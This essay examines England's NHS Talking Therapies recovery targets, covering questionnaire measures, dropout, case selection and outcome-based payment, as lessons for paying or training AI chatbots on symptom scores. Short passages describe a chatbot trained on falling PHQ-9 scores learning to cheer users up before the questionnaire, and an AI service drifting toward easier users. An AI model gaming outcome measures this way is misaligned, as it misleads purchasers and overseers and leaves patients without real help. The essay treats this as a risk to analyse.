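# Rewarding Deployed AI on Outcomes: Lessons from England's Talking-Therapies Recovery Targets

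## England's talking-therapies programme and the idea of rewarding AI on outcomes

NHS Talking Therapies is England's national programme of psychological treatment for adults with anxiety disorders and depression. The National Health Service (NHS) launched it in 2008 as Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) and renamed it in 2023. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2024-25* counted 1.81 million referrals and 670,419 completed courses of treatment that year, the courses averaging 8.4 sessions each.

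Patients fill in symptom questionnaires at every session, and the NHS publishes the share of patients who recover, nationally and for each service. The target was 50% for most of the programme's life. Buyers of AI systems have begun to use measured results in a similar way. A result such as a fall in a patient's symptom score can determine whether a company earns its fee or stays on the market, and a developer can also train the system on that result. England's programme offers a long record of how people and organisations behave when such a number matters to them.

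### What the programme offers and why England built it

The programme uses stepped care, in which patients generally start with the least intrusive treatment likely to help them. For milder depression and several anxiety disorders, this is a low-intensity treatment such as guided self-help, a psychoeducation group or an online course, coached by a psychological wellbeing practitioner. Patients who do not recover move up to high-intensity treatment, typically weekly sessions with a therapist trained in a particular method. The best known is cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. People with more severe depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or social anxiety should go straight to high-intensity treatment, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018). Anyone can refer themselves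 without first seeing a family doctor.

David Clark, a psychologist and the programme's national clinical adviser, gives the fullest account of its origins in *Implementing NICE guidelines for the psychological treatment of depression and anxiety disorders* (Clark, 2011). He traces the programme to two developments. From 2004 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments, reviewed the evidence on depression and anxiety and recommended psychological therapies that most patients could not get. Around the same time, a group of economists and clinicians argued that wider access would largely pay for itself by lowering welfare and medical costs and raising tax receipts. Their pamphlet, *The Depression Report*, went out with every copy of the *Observer* newspaper on 18 June 2006.

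The government first paid for two pilots, in Doncaster in northern England and Newham in east London. Together they saw more than 3,500 people in a year, and 56% of patients in Doncaster and 55% in Newham recovered. Newham also let people refer themselves. Their symptom scores were about as high as those of patients referred by doctors, and they matched the area's ethnic mix more closely, so the national programme kept self-referral.

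Neither pilot had a control group, and some of these patients would have got better anyway. Clark therefore looks separately at people who had been ill for more than six months. At each site, 52% of them recovered, while other studies suggest that 5–20% would have done so with little or no treatment. The argument is reasonable, though a comparison with other studies is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Clark concedes that natural recovery could explain much of the improvement in patients who had fallen ill recently. The government went ahead with £309 million over three years, enough to train up to 3,600 new therapists.

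### Two questionnaires at every session

The programme measures depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on which patients rate how often nine problems, such as "little interest or pleasure in doing things", have bothered them over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 does the same for anxiety with seven items, such as "feeling nervous, anxious or on edge", and its total runs from 0 to 21. A patient who scores 10 or more on the PHQ-9, or 8 or more on the GAD-7, counts as a clinical case, a status the programme calls "caseness". For some conditions, services replace the GAD-7 with a more specific scale because it doesn't cover symptoms such as compulsions or the intrusive memories of PTSD.

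Both scales are quick and cheap, and both consist entirely of the patient's own account of the past fortnight.

Services used to give patients questionnaires only at the start and end of therapy, if at all. Patients often stop coming without warning, so the final score was frequently missing. The pilots used this older method, with a different questionnaire, alongside a new one that asked patients at every session. The old method produced complete data for 6% of patients in Doncaster and 54% in Newham, compared with 99% and 88% for the new one. Clark reports that in Newham, patients who gave no final score under the old method had improved less than half as much as those who did. A service that averages only the complete records will therefore overestimate its results, probably without knowing it.

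Asking patients for scores at every session solves the problem, because the last available score can be used when there is no final one. NHS England now has outcome data for 98.5% of patients who complete a course of treatment. Therapists also use the scores to see whether a treatment is working, and review them with a supervisor. Using the last score means that whoever decides when treatment ends also decides which score counts, a side effect that nobody seems to have given much attention at the time.

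### The recovery target and what replaced it

From the beginning, the government expected half of patients to "move to recovery", meaning that they start treatment at caseness and finish below the threshold on both measures. The figure counts only people who attend at least two sessions. The 50% target reflected recovery rates in clinical trials, and the pilots had exceeded it.

The national programme did not do so for a long time. In its first year, to September 2009, 42% of patients recovered, and at the end of the second year the average was 40%. NHS England's *NHS welcomes record high recovery rate for common mental illness* (2018) gives 49.3% for 2016/17 and calls this a rise of 7 per cent on 2012/13. If that means percentage points, as seems likely, the rate was still around 42% four years after the launch.

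Services in those years also had a target to treat 15% of the estimated 6.1 million people with anxiety or depression each year. In the Health Foundation's *IAPT and targets* (2015), the policy analyst Felicity Dormon looked at the first quarter of 2015, when both targets fell due. Services had reached an annual access rate of 15.6%, after what Dormon took to be a huge last-minute effort, and a recovery rate of 45.4%. Local recovery rates varied widely, with 20 areas at 60% or above and 14 below 30%. Dormon suggested that the push to treat more people had arguably held recovery back. She also thought the targets had made talking therapy a higher priority within the NHS than it would otherwise have been, though she accepted that nobody can know what would have happened without them.

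The monthly recovery rate first reached the 50% target in January 2017. The first full year above the target was 2017/18, at 50.8%, according to NHS Digital's *Psychological Therapies, Annual report on the use of IAPT services*. In 2024/25, the rate was 50.5%. A rate that rises to its target and is still just above it years later invites suspicion, but the same pattern would appear if the target had been a good guess at what these treatments can do.

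In 2024 the NHS changed the headline measures. NHS England's *2024/25 priorities and operational planning guidance* (2024) set targets for at least 67% of patients to show reliable improvement and 48% reliable recovery. Reliable improvement is a fall in score larger than the questionnaire's measurement error, which the programme sets at 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7, with no comparable worsening on the other scale. Reliable recovery requires both reliable improvement and recovery. The older measure was weak because a patient whose anxiety was already below the threshold could go from 10 to 9 on the PHQ-9 and count as recovered.

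NHS England's *Medium Term Planning Framework*, the current planning guidance, raises the standard for reliable improvement from 69% in 2026/27 to 71% in 2028/29, and the standard for reliable recovery from 51% to 53%. It is unclear which figures apply now, because NHS England's *Service standards* web page lists 69% and 51% in one place and 68% and 50% in another.

The programme falls slightly short of its targets on either reading. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance August 2026* (2026) reports rates of 67.8% for reliable improvement and 47.5% for reliable recovery. The more detailed releases still include the plain recovery rate. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance May 2026* (2026) reports a plain recovery rate of 50.7% and a reliable recovery rate of 48.1%, so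 about one recovery in twenty failed the stricter test.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar wording, that when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure. One way to see why is to split a measured improvement into two parts, *S* = *H* + *E*, where *H* is the real change in health and *E* is everything else that moves the score, such as a good week, the mix of patients, or someone's mood when filling in the questionnaire. While nobody gains from *S*, there is no particular reason for *E* to drift upwards, and a better average usually means healthier patients. Once *S* is rewarded, a point gained through *E* earns as much as a point gained through *H*,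 and may be much easier to gain. *H* need not fall, because the same pressure can raise both, but it is hard to work out how much of an observed rise comes from each.

The law therefore applies to a measure that carries consequences, and much less to one that only describes. The programme uses the same score for both purposes. A therapist who sees a patient's PHQ-9 stuck at 17 for a month learns that the treatment needs rethinking, and has nothing to gain from a flattering score. But the score also goes into the service's published recovery rate, which managers have to defend to their funders. The stakes have also grown, because a 2018 national payment rule called for part of services' income to depend on outcomes.

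NHS England is aware of the danger. The manual lists practices that may improve a service's figures without helping patients, such as concentrating on people with milder problems and discharging patients the moment they cross the recovery threshold. Some services have probably done these things, but the list is a warning and doesn't show how many do.

### Three ways to reward an AI system on outcomes

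Suppose a company sells a chatbot that offers guided self-help, and its users complete the PHQ-9 once a week. "Outcome reward" here means any use of measured results to shape an AI system, and the company could base one on these scores in three quite different ways.

A regulator or purchaser could use recovery rates as an audit standard. It might require that half of users who start at caseness recover, and remove the product from an approved list if they do not. The company could respond by improving the chatbot, but it could also change whom it admits or what it counts as finishing the course. The model changes only if the company changes it, although a company that tries several versions and releases the one with the best recovery rate is already selecting models on the measure. England's national standards work in much the same way for therapy services.

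The scores could also be a condition of payment, so that the purchaser pays in full only when enough users improve. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, has begun to do this in a scheme called ACCESS. The company again responds to the scores, but its incentive differs from that under an audit, where it has little to gain from results beyond the pass mark. A fee for each improved user gives it a reason to help every additional user improve. The company also controls how the model learns, and the simplest way to earn more may be to train the model on the same number that the purchaser pays for. Both the company and the model would then be responding to the scores.

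Finally, a developer can use the scores directly as a training signal, whether or not any money depends on them. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat behaviour that was followed by a high reward. If the reward is a drop in the PHQ-9 score, then over many thousands of conversations the chatbot will do more of whatever tended to come before a drop. That might be good therapy, but it might equally be cheering people up just before the questionnaire arrives. The chatbot could develop this habit without anyone at the company intending or noticing it.

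England's experience is most relevant to audit and payment, where people in organisations decide how to respond to a number. It is less relevant to training. A therapist who nudges a patient towards a lower score can recognise what is happening and has professional norms against it, while a model in training has only the restraints its developers have managed to build in.

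## What the recovery rate counts and whom it leaves out

About half of the people who complete a course of treatment in NHS Talking Therapies recover, but most referrals do not lead to a completed course. Interpreting the 50% rate requires knowing when a patient counts as recovered and who is left out of the calculation.

### Recovery, reliable improvement and reliable recovery

All three outcomes compare a patient's first scores with the last ones. Recovery depends on the thresholds, while reliable improvement depends only on how far a score falls (at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7). A patient who started below the thresholds can therefore still show reliable improvement. Reliable recovery requires both. NHS England says in its manual that it tracks improvement as well as recovery because many patients get much better without fully recovering.

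Three invented patients show how far the definitions can differ. Each has a GAD-7 score of 5 throughout, below the threshold of 8, so only the depression score matters.

| Patient | First PHQ-9 | Last PHQ-9 | Recovery | Reliable improvement | Reliable recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 10 | 9 | Yes | No | No |
| Brian | 24 | 12 | No | Yes | No |
| Carol | 18 | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Amira probably feels much as she did when she arrived, since a one-point drop is well within the questionnaire's measurement error, but she counts as recovered. Brian's score has halved, but he is still above the threshold, so in the recovery rate he looks the same as someone treatment did not help at all. A service would report 100% recovery if all its patients were like Amira and 0% if they were all like Brian, even though Brian improved far more.

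A rise in anxiety can also keep an improvement in depression from counting. Suppose Carol's PHQ-9 score had fallen by 11 points, but her GAD-7 score had risen from 5 to 9. She would not count as recovered, because she would finish at caseness for anxiety. She would not count as reliably improved either, because a 4-point rise on the GAD-7 is a reliable worsening. Nor would she count as having deteriorated, because that requires a reliable rise on one scale without a reliable fall on the other.

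The scales that replace the GAD-7 for some conditions have their own thresholds and reliable-change values. The PTSD checklist has a threshold of 32 and a reliable change of 10 points. The scale for obsessive-compulsive disorder has a threshold of 40 and a reliable change of 32 points, which is a large change to require. A patient whose score on it falls from 60 to 35 is comfortably below the threshold, but would need to lose another 7 points to show reliable improvement, unless their PHQ-9 score had also fallen by 6.

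### The formula and the two-session rule

The recovery rate is a simple fraction:

recovery rate = recoveries ÷ (completed courses − completed courses that began below caseness) × 100

The subtraction is there because a person who was never a clinical case cannot stop being one. In December 2025, according to NHS England, 50,951 referrals finished a course of treatment and 2,381 of them had started below caseness. That leaves 48,570, of whom 23,613 recovered:

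23,613 ÷ (50,951 − 2,381) × 100 = 48.6%

Reliable recovery has the same denominator, and 22,262 patients, or 45.8%, achieved it. Another 1,351 patients therefore recovered that month without reliably improving, as Amira did. The reliable improvement rate uses all 50,951 completed courses as its denominator, and 33,897 patients, or 66.5%, reliably improved. Because the denominators differ, subtracting 45.8 from 66.5 doesn't quite give the share of patients who improved but remained ill.

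If a patient completes a course but has no final score, the programme codes them as not recovered, on the principle that it should claim only recoveries it can demonstrate. This cautious rule now affects very few people, because almost everyone who completes a course has a first and a last score.

The rule that decides who is included in the recovery rate has a much larger effect. A course of treatment means at least two clinical sessions before discharge, and it covers everything that happens during one referral. In NHS England's example, a patient has three sessions of guided self-help and then three of CBT, and all six count as one course. If self-help does nothing for this patient and CBT works, the service records one recovery and no failure. That seems fair, since stepped care is meant to work this way.

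A patient who leaves after the second session has therefore "completed" a course, and the score from that session becomes the final score. The recovery rate leaves out people who drop out before a second session but includes those who drop out later, often with scores that are still high, so the criticism that it ignores dropouts is only partly right. *Adherence to NHS Talking Therapies* (Parylo, Ali and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation that NHS England commissioned, cites evidence that a typical patient needs at least five sessions to reach reliable recovery, the outcome specified in the national standard. Part of the evaluation's purpose was to find out what services could do about patients who stop after two, three or four sessions.

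The way a service records the first appointment also affects which patients are counted. This appointment is mostly an assessment, and the worker can code it as either "assessment" or "assessment and treatment". Only the second code counts towards the two sessions that make up a completed course. The manual allows it when a significant part of the appointment was spent on something like psychoeducation, handing over self-help materials or explaining the treatment that will start next time. If a patient attends this appointment and one treatment session and then stops coming, the "assessment and treatment" code means they have completed a course and will probably count as a failure. With the "assessment" code, they are left out of the recovery rate. Services write their own criteria for choosing between the codes, so two services could give identical patients the same treatment and report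 somewhat different rates.

### What happens before a second session

*The 2018 UK NHS Digital annual report* (Moller, Ryans and colleagues, 2019) uses the published figures for 2017/18 to show when people leave. Of the 1,376,920 referrals that ended that year, 29% ended before the service had seen the person, 2% after it had seen the person but given no treatment, and 29% after a single appointment. The remaining 40% reached two sessions and so completed a course.

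Missed appointments account for a good part of this. Sweetman, Knapp and colleagues (2023), in *Risk factors for initial appointment non-attendance*, used referral data from a sample of services between 2010 and 2014. A third of people missed their assessment, and nearly half missed their first treatment appointment. Attendance at the assessment depended on how people had been referred, and attendance at the first treatment session was also related to the type and severity of their problem.

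More recent figures are similar. In *Does the NHS Talking Therapies service have an attrition problem?*, Bagri (2024) followed the flow of patients in 2023/24 for the Nuffield Trust, a health-policy research organisation. Of about 1.8 million referrals, 37% finished a course of treatment. Services recorded that 16% of referrals ended without an assessment, 11% ended because the person declined the treatment on offer, 20% were unsuitable or ended by mutual agreement, and 23% ended with treatment incomplete. They marked only 25% as complete. The 37% overlaps with the other categories because a patient who stops coming after three sessions can be discharged as "incomplete" and still meet the two-session rule.

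Among those who finished a course, 47% reliably recovered, 26% showed no change and 6% got worse. Bagri reports that around 300,000 people, only 17% of those who sought help, completed treatment and reliably recovered. The 17% is a share of all referrals, including those that ended before anyone from the service had spoken to the person, so it is not a success rate for treatment.

The 17% is also approximate. The NHS counts referrals, so a person who is referred twice appears twice. Some of the people who finished treatment in 2023/24 were also referred the year before, so they aren't counted in that year's referrals. Referral numbers have been fairly stable lately, so this mismatch in timing probably makes little difference to the proportion.

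The recovery rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Burke, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery, completion and further referral after Improving Access to Psychological Therapies*, calculated it three ways for 2022/23. Just under half of those who attended two or more sessions recovered. The same recoveries made up about 28% of everyone who started treatment and about 19% of everyone referred. All three figures are correct. The first is useful to someone already some way into therapy, while the 19% is more useful to a family doctor who wants to know how a patient is likely to fare after referral.

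The published statistics contain no outcomes for people who attended only once. Michael Scott, a Liverpool psychologist and persistent critic of the programme, obtained unpublished data on this group through a freedom of information request. *‘Thanks, but no thanks’* (Scott, 2024) reports that 45% of patients do not complete treatment and 29.1% attend just one session. The one-session group is about half the size of the group that attends two or more, though this varies with the disorder. These figures are consistent only if the percentages are shares of people who entered treatment, since 29.1% is roughly half of the 55% who complete a course. Moller and colleagues' figures for 2017/18 imply a larger one-session group, about seven people for every ten who completed a course. Services may have become better at keeping people since then, or the two counts may use different definitions.

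Waiting times may partly explain why people drop out at this point. PoliticsHome reported in *Falling Mental Health Waiting Lists "Skewed" By Drop-Outs* (2023) that patients in 2021/22 waited an average of 21 days for a first treatment appointment and then 50 days between the first and the second. The national waiting-time standard covers only the first wait. Anyone who gives up during the second is left out of the recovery rate, although nobody seems to have measured how many people leave because of the wait.

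Bagri found that the share of referrals finishing treatment had barely changed in ten years, while the recovery rate rose from around 45% to 50%. That share should have fallen if services had been raising the rate by losing more patients before the second session, so these figures don't suggest that services reached their target that way. The mix of patients who finished treatment could still have changed, which the totals would not show.

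### Who leaves early

The people left out of the recovery rate differ in some obvious ways from those it counts, so leaving them out can distort it. The best recent evidence comes from Norfolk and Waveney, an area of eastern England with about a million residents. Burke and colleagues analysed administrative records of 121,534 referrals, made by 87,716 patients between April 2019 and March 2023. They used a statistical model to estimate how age, gender, ethnicity and local deprivation were each related to completing treatment and to recovering, adjusting for the other factors.

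This study counts treatment as completed only if the service discharged the patient with the code for completing scheduled treatment, which is a stricter definition than the national figures use. Only 25.8% of referrals with a known outcome had that code. In 30.6% the patient declined the treatment offered, in 21.8% the patient dropped out, and in 11.5% the service was unsuitable and directed the patient elsewhere. The share declining treatment is almost three times Bagri's national figure, which may reflect local coding habits more than differences in Norfolk's patients.

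Services recorded whether the patient had recovered in 26.3% of referrals, and 54.5% of those patients had. Recoveries were a much smaller share of all referrals, at 18.5% in 2021/22. That year is a safer guide than the four years together because the study's records for 2019/20 have unusually few recovery results, apparently due to a change in recording.

Younger people were much less likely to complete treatment. Among those aged 18 to 24, 18.5% did, compared with 30.5% of those aged 36 to 70. Younger people who stayed in treatment were also less likely to recover. The recovery rate was 42.6% among 16- and 17-year-olds and 70.7% among people over 70. After adjustment, the odds of recovery for 16- and 17-year-olds were half those of the 36-to-70 group. Halving the odds would, for example, lower a 50% chance of recovery to about 33%.

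Deprivation had a similar effect. The researchers sorted neighbourhoods into ten bands, and both completion and recovery rates rose fairly steadily from the poorest band to the richest. Moller and colleagues report the same pattern for recovery in national data, with a rate of 41.0% in the most deprived areas of England in 2017/18 and 58.1% in the least deprived.

The published recovery rate understates how badly a group fares when its members both drop out of treatment more often and recover less often. Suppose that in a wealthy district 60% of people who start treatment reach a second session and 60% of those recover, while in a poor district both figures are 45%. The published recovery rates would be 60% and 45%. As shares of everyone who started, recoveries would be 36% and about 20%, a much wider gap in relative terms.

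Men had lower odds than women of completing treatment (odds ratio 0.8) but slightly higher odds of recovering (1.1). This may be because men who were doing badly were more likely to leave before anyone could record it, though the study cannot test this. People recorded as gender-fluid, non-binary or gender-neutral had lower odds of both completing treatment (0.7) and recovering (0.6), but they made up only 0.5% of referrals. Ethnicity made no difference to recovery, but that result deserves some caution because the researchers had to put all minority groups into one category and ethnicity was unknown for 16% of the records.

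The study's main weakness is that its model doesn't account for how ill people were at the start. Other research has found that patients with milder symptoms are more likely to recover. If people in poorer areas arrive with more severe symptoms, some of the difference that Burke and colleagues attribute to deprivation may be due to severity. They acknowledge that factors missing from their data could have affected the results. The cause hardly matters for judging the recovery rate, however, because the people in the denominator are older and better off than the people who ask for help, and both characteristics are associated with better results.

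### What the programme says in reply

NHS England has a reasonable answer to much of this. Its manual recognises both a course of therapy and an assessment with simple advice and, where appropriate, directions to another service as valid work. The assessment and advice usually take a single session. Someone with very mild problems may need only a good conversation and some reassurance. Someone whose low mood comes from unmanageable debt may be better off with a debt adviser, and a person with psychosis or an eating disorder needs a specialist team. Recording these people as therapy failures would be unfair to the service and would give staff a reason to keep patients they ought to send elsewhere.

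Open access makes such cases more common, because a service that anyone can contact without seeing a doctor is bound to attract some people it can't help. Bagri found that 69% of referrals in 2023/24 were self-referrals. The programme was renamed partly because people had mistaken it for a gateway to mental health services in general.

Still, the programme does not regard the current level of attrition as ideal. Its manual says that many people are not getting a course of treatment, partly because of inappropriate referrals, and aims for at least 60% of people assessed to go on to treatment. Parylo and colleagues report that in 2024/25 about 55% of people who started with the programme completed a course. Since April 2024 the national access target has counted completed courses, whereas the previous target also counted people seen only once.

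Leaving out patients who came once also has a practical defence, because an outcome is the difference between two scores and these patients have only one. The programme therefore cannot say how they fared, but it could still count them as not recovered, as it already does with patients who attend twice but have no final score. Burke and colleagues suggest reporting an intention-to-treat rate, which is recoveries as a share of everyone who starts treatment.

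Such a rate would err in the other direction, because some people leave once they feel better. Parylo and colleagues list this among the common reasons for dropping out, along with inconvenient appointments, a breakdown in the relationship with the therapist and dislike of group sessions. Burke and colleagues cite research on depressed adolescents who stopped therapy early. Some had got what they needed, while others found therapy unhelpful or had too much upheaval in their lives to continue.

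In 2022/23, about 28% of those who started treatment had a recorded recovery, and about another 45% did not reach a second session. If none of that second group got better, the share of starters who recovered was 28%, and if all of them did, it was a little over 70%. The true share is surely in between, and there are reasons to think it is nearer the lower figure. In the Newham pilot, patients without final scores had improved much less than the others. The NHS, explaining why people drop out, told PoliticsHome that most of those who do not complete a course have more serious mental health problems. This also implies that the recovery rate describes the less seriously ill.

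### Recovery with and without treatment

Even a rate that covered everyone would not show how many people recovered because of treatment. That also depends on how many would have recovered anyway. Suppose the published rate is 50%. Treatment accounts for 30 percentage points of that if 20% of patients would have recovered without the service, but only 10 if 40% would have.

One reason why people improve without help is regression to the mean. Depression and anxiety scores go up and down, and people tend to ask for help when they feel particularly bad. A later reading will then usually be lower, simply because the earlier one was unusually high. The size of the effect depends on how much scores vary around each person's normal level. Suppose that the people who might use a service have an average score of *m*, and that a fraction *r* of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences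 between people, with the rest being temporary ups and downs. In the simplest model, someone who scores *x* today can expect a later score of

*m* + *r*(*x* − *m*)

With invented values of *m* = 8 and *r* = 0.7, a person who scores 16 on the PHQ-9 can expect to score 13.6 next time, a fall of 2.4 points without treatment. A person who scores 11 can expect about 10, which is right at the threshold, so nearly half of the people who start on 11 would be below it at the next reading. Patients who start just above the threshold are therefore most likely to "recover" by chance.

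The newer standard of reliable recovery helps with this. A fall of 6 points is unlikely to happen by chance, and someone who starts on 11 would have to reach 5. But the margin allows only for error in the questionnaire. If someone was very unwell in January and really is better in March, the change counts as reliable whatever caused it.

Some patients recover naturally, meaning the problem itself goes away without treatment. Imagine a man who loses his job, becomes depressed and scores 14 at his first appointment. During the seven-week wait for the second, he finds work. He attends, scores 7, and agrees with the therapist that he doesn't need to come back. He counts as having completed a course of treatment and reliably recovered, though the service did almost nothing to cause his recovery. Clark's figure of 5–20% for natural recovery doesn't cover him, because it applied to people who had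 been ill for more than six months. Other patients would have got worse without treatment, so a steady score may conceal a real benefit to them.

The programme defends its recovery rates mainly by comparing them with those in clinical trials. The treatments it offers did better than control conditions in those trials, and its recovery rates are broadly similar to theirs, which suggests that the treatments work about as well in ordinary services. Wakefield and colleagues reviewed ten years of the programme's results and reached much the same view of the recovery rates. Scott (2020) argues that the comparison does not hold, because the programme's patients are a mixed group without formal diagnoses and nobody checks systematically whether therapists deliver the treatments that the trials tested. The studies also concentrate on people who attended at least twice.

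These objections are serious, especially the lack of a comparison group. Scott's alternative is less convincing. He cites a study of more than 11,000 people in counselling and therapy before the programme existed, in which five or six out of ten recovered, and concludes that the programme has added nothing. But those people were also having therapy, and the study measured their recovery with a different questionnaire. At most, the comparison suggests that the new services were no better than the old ones for people who got treatment. It doesn't show how people would do without therapy, and it omits the large number who could not get any before 2008. Scott's later claim that patients who complete treatment do no better than on a placebo has the same problem as the programme's claims, because no placebo group was drawn from the same patients.

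The data the programme already collects can support fairer comparisons, at least for changes in how services work. Parylo and colleagues tested whether local efforts to keep patients in treatment were succeeding, including clearer information about therapy, more flexible appointments and support during the wait. They matched each service with similar services that had not made the change and compared how results changed over time in the two groups, so that an improvement that happened everywhere would not count as an effect of the change. The gains were small, about one or two percentage points a year in the share of patients attending at least five sessions and in the share reliably recovering, and many of the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. The participating services had also come forward or been approached through professional networks, so they may have been keener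 than most. This method can show whether one way of running a service beats another, but not what would have happened to the patients with no service at all, because every service in the comparison was treating people.

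## Case selection: which patients raise the rate

A service can raise its recovery rate without improving its treatment by taking on people who are more likely to recover. Case selection is any process by which patients' expected outcomes affect whom a service accepts, sends elsewhere or keeps. Managers may do it deliberately, but it can also happen unintentionally through referral criteria that everyone involved considers sensible.

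### Selection and triage

Services are often right to turn a patient away. NHS England has them assess each referred patient for suitability before choosing a treatment. Proper triage means sending a patient elsewhere because another service would help more.

In triage, a clinician compares how the patient would fare in this service with how they would fare elsewhere, whereas case selection depends on whether the patient is more or less likely to recover than the service's average patient. The two can look identical from outside, since both may end with a letter declining the referral.

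On average, a patient raises a service's recovery rate if their chance of recovery is above the current rate, however little the treatment contributes. At a service with a 50% recovery rate, a man with severe, long-standing depression might have a 25% chance of recovering, compared with 10% with anything else available to him. Good triage would keep him because he would do worse anywhere else, but accepting him lowers the rate on average. A woman with a mild problem that began last month might have a 75% chance of recovering with therapy and a 70% chance without it. Accepting her raises the rate on average, although therapy improves her chance by only 5 percentage points.

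### One service judged by three rules

In *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service*, Wheeler, Orbell and Rakow (2023) worked out which patients raise the rate at a single service. They applied three definitions of success to 7,064 cases from January 2009 to February 2012, all with first and last scores on both questionnaires.

The first was the programme's own recovery rule. The second, clinically significant change, works the same way with slightly different thresholds (9 on the PHQ-9 and 10 on the GAD-7). The third, reliable change, requires a fall of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 and at least 5 on the GAD-7, regardless of the thresholds. It is stricter than the programme's reliable improvement, which requires a large enough fall on only one scale. For each rule, the researchers dropped patients whose starting scores made success impossible, leaving roughly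 6,200 cases each time.

Success depended heavily on how depressed patients were at the start:

| Starting PHQ-9 score | Recovery | Clinically significant change | Reliable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (5–9) | 61.5% | 63.5% | 21.1% |
| Moderate (10–14) | 48.6% | 49.8% | 34.4% |
| Moderately severe (15–19) | 35.3% | 37.4% | 41.1% |
| Severe (20–27) | 22.9% | 23.2% | 40.6% |

Patients with mild depression scores were more than two and a half times as likely as those with severe scores to count as recovered, but about half as likely to show reliable change. The recovery rate was likewise lower for patients with severe anxiety than for those with mild anxiety (27.6% against 55.7%), while their rate of reliable change was higher (42.2% against 23.2%). Both patterns held after Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for age, employment, deprivation, attendance and several other characteristics.

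Much of this is arithmetic, because a patient who starts at 22 on the PHQ-9 has to drop 13 points to get below the threshold, while one who starts at 10 has to drop only one. Under the recovery rule, patients in the "mild" row were already below the depression threshold and counted as clinical cases only because of their anxiety, so they had only their anxiety score to bring down. Reliable change is hard for patients with low starting scores, because someone who starts at 7 has to get down to 1. Wheeler and colleagues therefore expect the same reversal in other settings, though they tested only one service and two questionnaires.

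Later data also show that patients who start with more severe symptoms are less likely to recover. Stochl, Soneson and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of patient-reported outcome trajectories and symptomatic recovery*, studied patients of two NHS trusts in 2018. Each extra point on the starting PHQ-9 lowered the odds of recovery by about 6%, so a patient who started ten points higher had just over half the odds. But the more severe patients improved faster, and a ten-point starting gap between two patients shrank on average to about 7.5 points by the seventh session. Some of that is probably regression to the mean, and Stochl and colleagues warn that severe patients have more room to improve.

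Some patients bring the rate down under all three rules. In Wheeler and colleagues' service, 28.9% of people who were long-term sick recovered, compared with 46.2% of people in work. Switching to reliable change barely raised the rate for the long-term sick, to 29.2%, compared with 42.6% for people in work. Students also did poorly. The widest gap was in attendance. Of the patients who came to more than three-quarters of the sessions offered, 57.5% recovered, compared with 14.8% of those who came to less than a quarter. A service that could predict who would attend would have good reason to prefer those patients, whichever rule its funders used.

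### The same treatment with different patients

Suppose a service treats 100 patients, 40 with mild depression scores and 60 with severe ones, and each group recovers at the rate in the table. The service's recovery rate is

(40 × 61.5% + 60 × 22.9%) ÷ 100 = 38.3%

The next year it treats 70 mild patients and 30 severe ones, with the same therapists giving the same treatment:

(70 × 61.5% + 30 × 22.9%) ÷ 100 = 49.9%

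The rate rises by almost 12 points, nearly reaching the old 50% target, although nobody has had better care. Under reliable change, the same shift lowers the score from 32.8% to 27.0%, so managers would have had a reason to make the opposite shift.

Few services could change their mix of patients that much in a year, but a smaller change still raises the recovery rate. Replacing ten severe patients in every hundred with mild ones adds 3.9 points. The national rate in 2016/17 was 49.3%, and on these figures, replacing about two in every hundred would have taken it past the target. There is no evidence that the programme reached the target this way, but such a small shift would be hard to detect.

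England's current headline measures are reliable improvement and reliable recovery. A shift towards milder patients would probably lower the reliable improvement rate, because that measure has no threshold and milder patients have less room for a reliable fall in their scores. The effect on reliable recovery, which NHS England describes as the most stringent measure, is harder to predict. Reliable recovery requires both a reliable fall and crossing a threshold, and milder patients start closer to the threshold. Wheeler and colleagues did not test that combination.

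The mix of patients can change without anyone planning it. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that this could happen by trial and improvement, as small changes in referral and acceptance persist when the figures get better. A manager might tighten the criteria because the waiting list is long. The recovery rate then rises a little, and nobody sees a reason to loosen the criteria again. An AI service that decides which users to route elsewhere could gradually change its mix of users in the same way.

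### The 2018 payment rule

For a while it looked as though a service's income would depend partly on its outcomes. Under the NHS's price rules for 2017–19, local commissioners, the bodies that buy care for an area, had to link part of each service's payment to ten measures. *IAPT PBR Workshop* (Wright, Campbell and Boul, 2017), a presentation to NHS staff in Yorkshire, set out a trial run from April 2017 and full use by April 2018. By default, half of the outcome money depended on symptom scores and the rest on measures such as patient satisfaction, employment and whether enough older people used the service.

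An earlier design, Monitor and NHS England's *Improving Access to Psychological Therapies*, explains how the clinical part worked (Monitor was a regulator of NHS providers). A service earned nothing for a patient who did not reliably improve, and the full amount for one who reliably improved and recovered. For a patient who reliably improved but stayed above the threshold, it earned a fraction:

share of payment = (first score − last score) ÷ (first score − threshold)

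Brian, the invented patient whose PHQ-9 score fell from 24 to 12, would have earned his service 86% of the full amount (12 ÷ 14). Amira, whose score fell from 10 to 9, would have earned it nothing.

Severe patients are more likely to show reliable change, the first condition for payment, and Wheeler and colleagues conclude that the rule therefore favoured them. But the size of the payment also depended on the starting score. A service earned the full amount for a patient whose score fell from 15 to 9, but only 43% of it for one whose score fell by the same 6 points from 24. In Wheeler and colleagues' data, the moderately severe group was as likely as the severe group to achieve reliable change. Services therefore probably earned the most from moderately severe patients, who had room for a 6-point fall but were closer to recovery than severe patients. Services received no clinical payment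 for patients who started below caseness.

The designers suggested a higher basic fee, payable whatever the outcome, for patients with more complex needs, so that services would not "cherry pick" the easier ones. The sums at stake were also small. The guidance that Wright and colleagues presented recommended starting with at least 5% of the contract's value tied to outcomes. At that minimum, 2.5% would depend on symptom scores, or roughly £15 a patient at their average cost of about £620.

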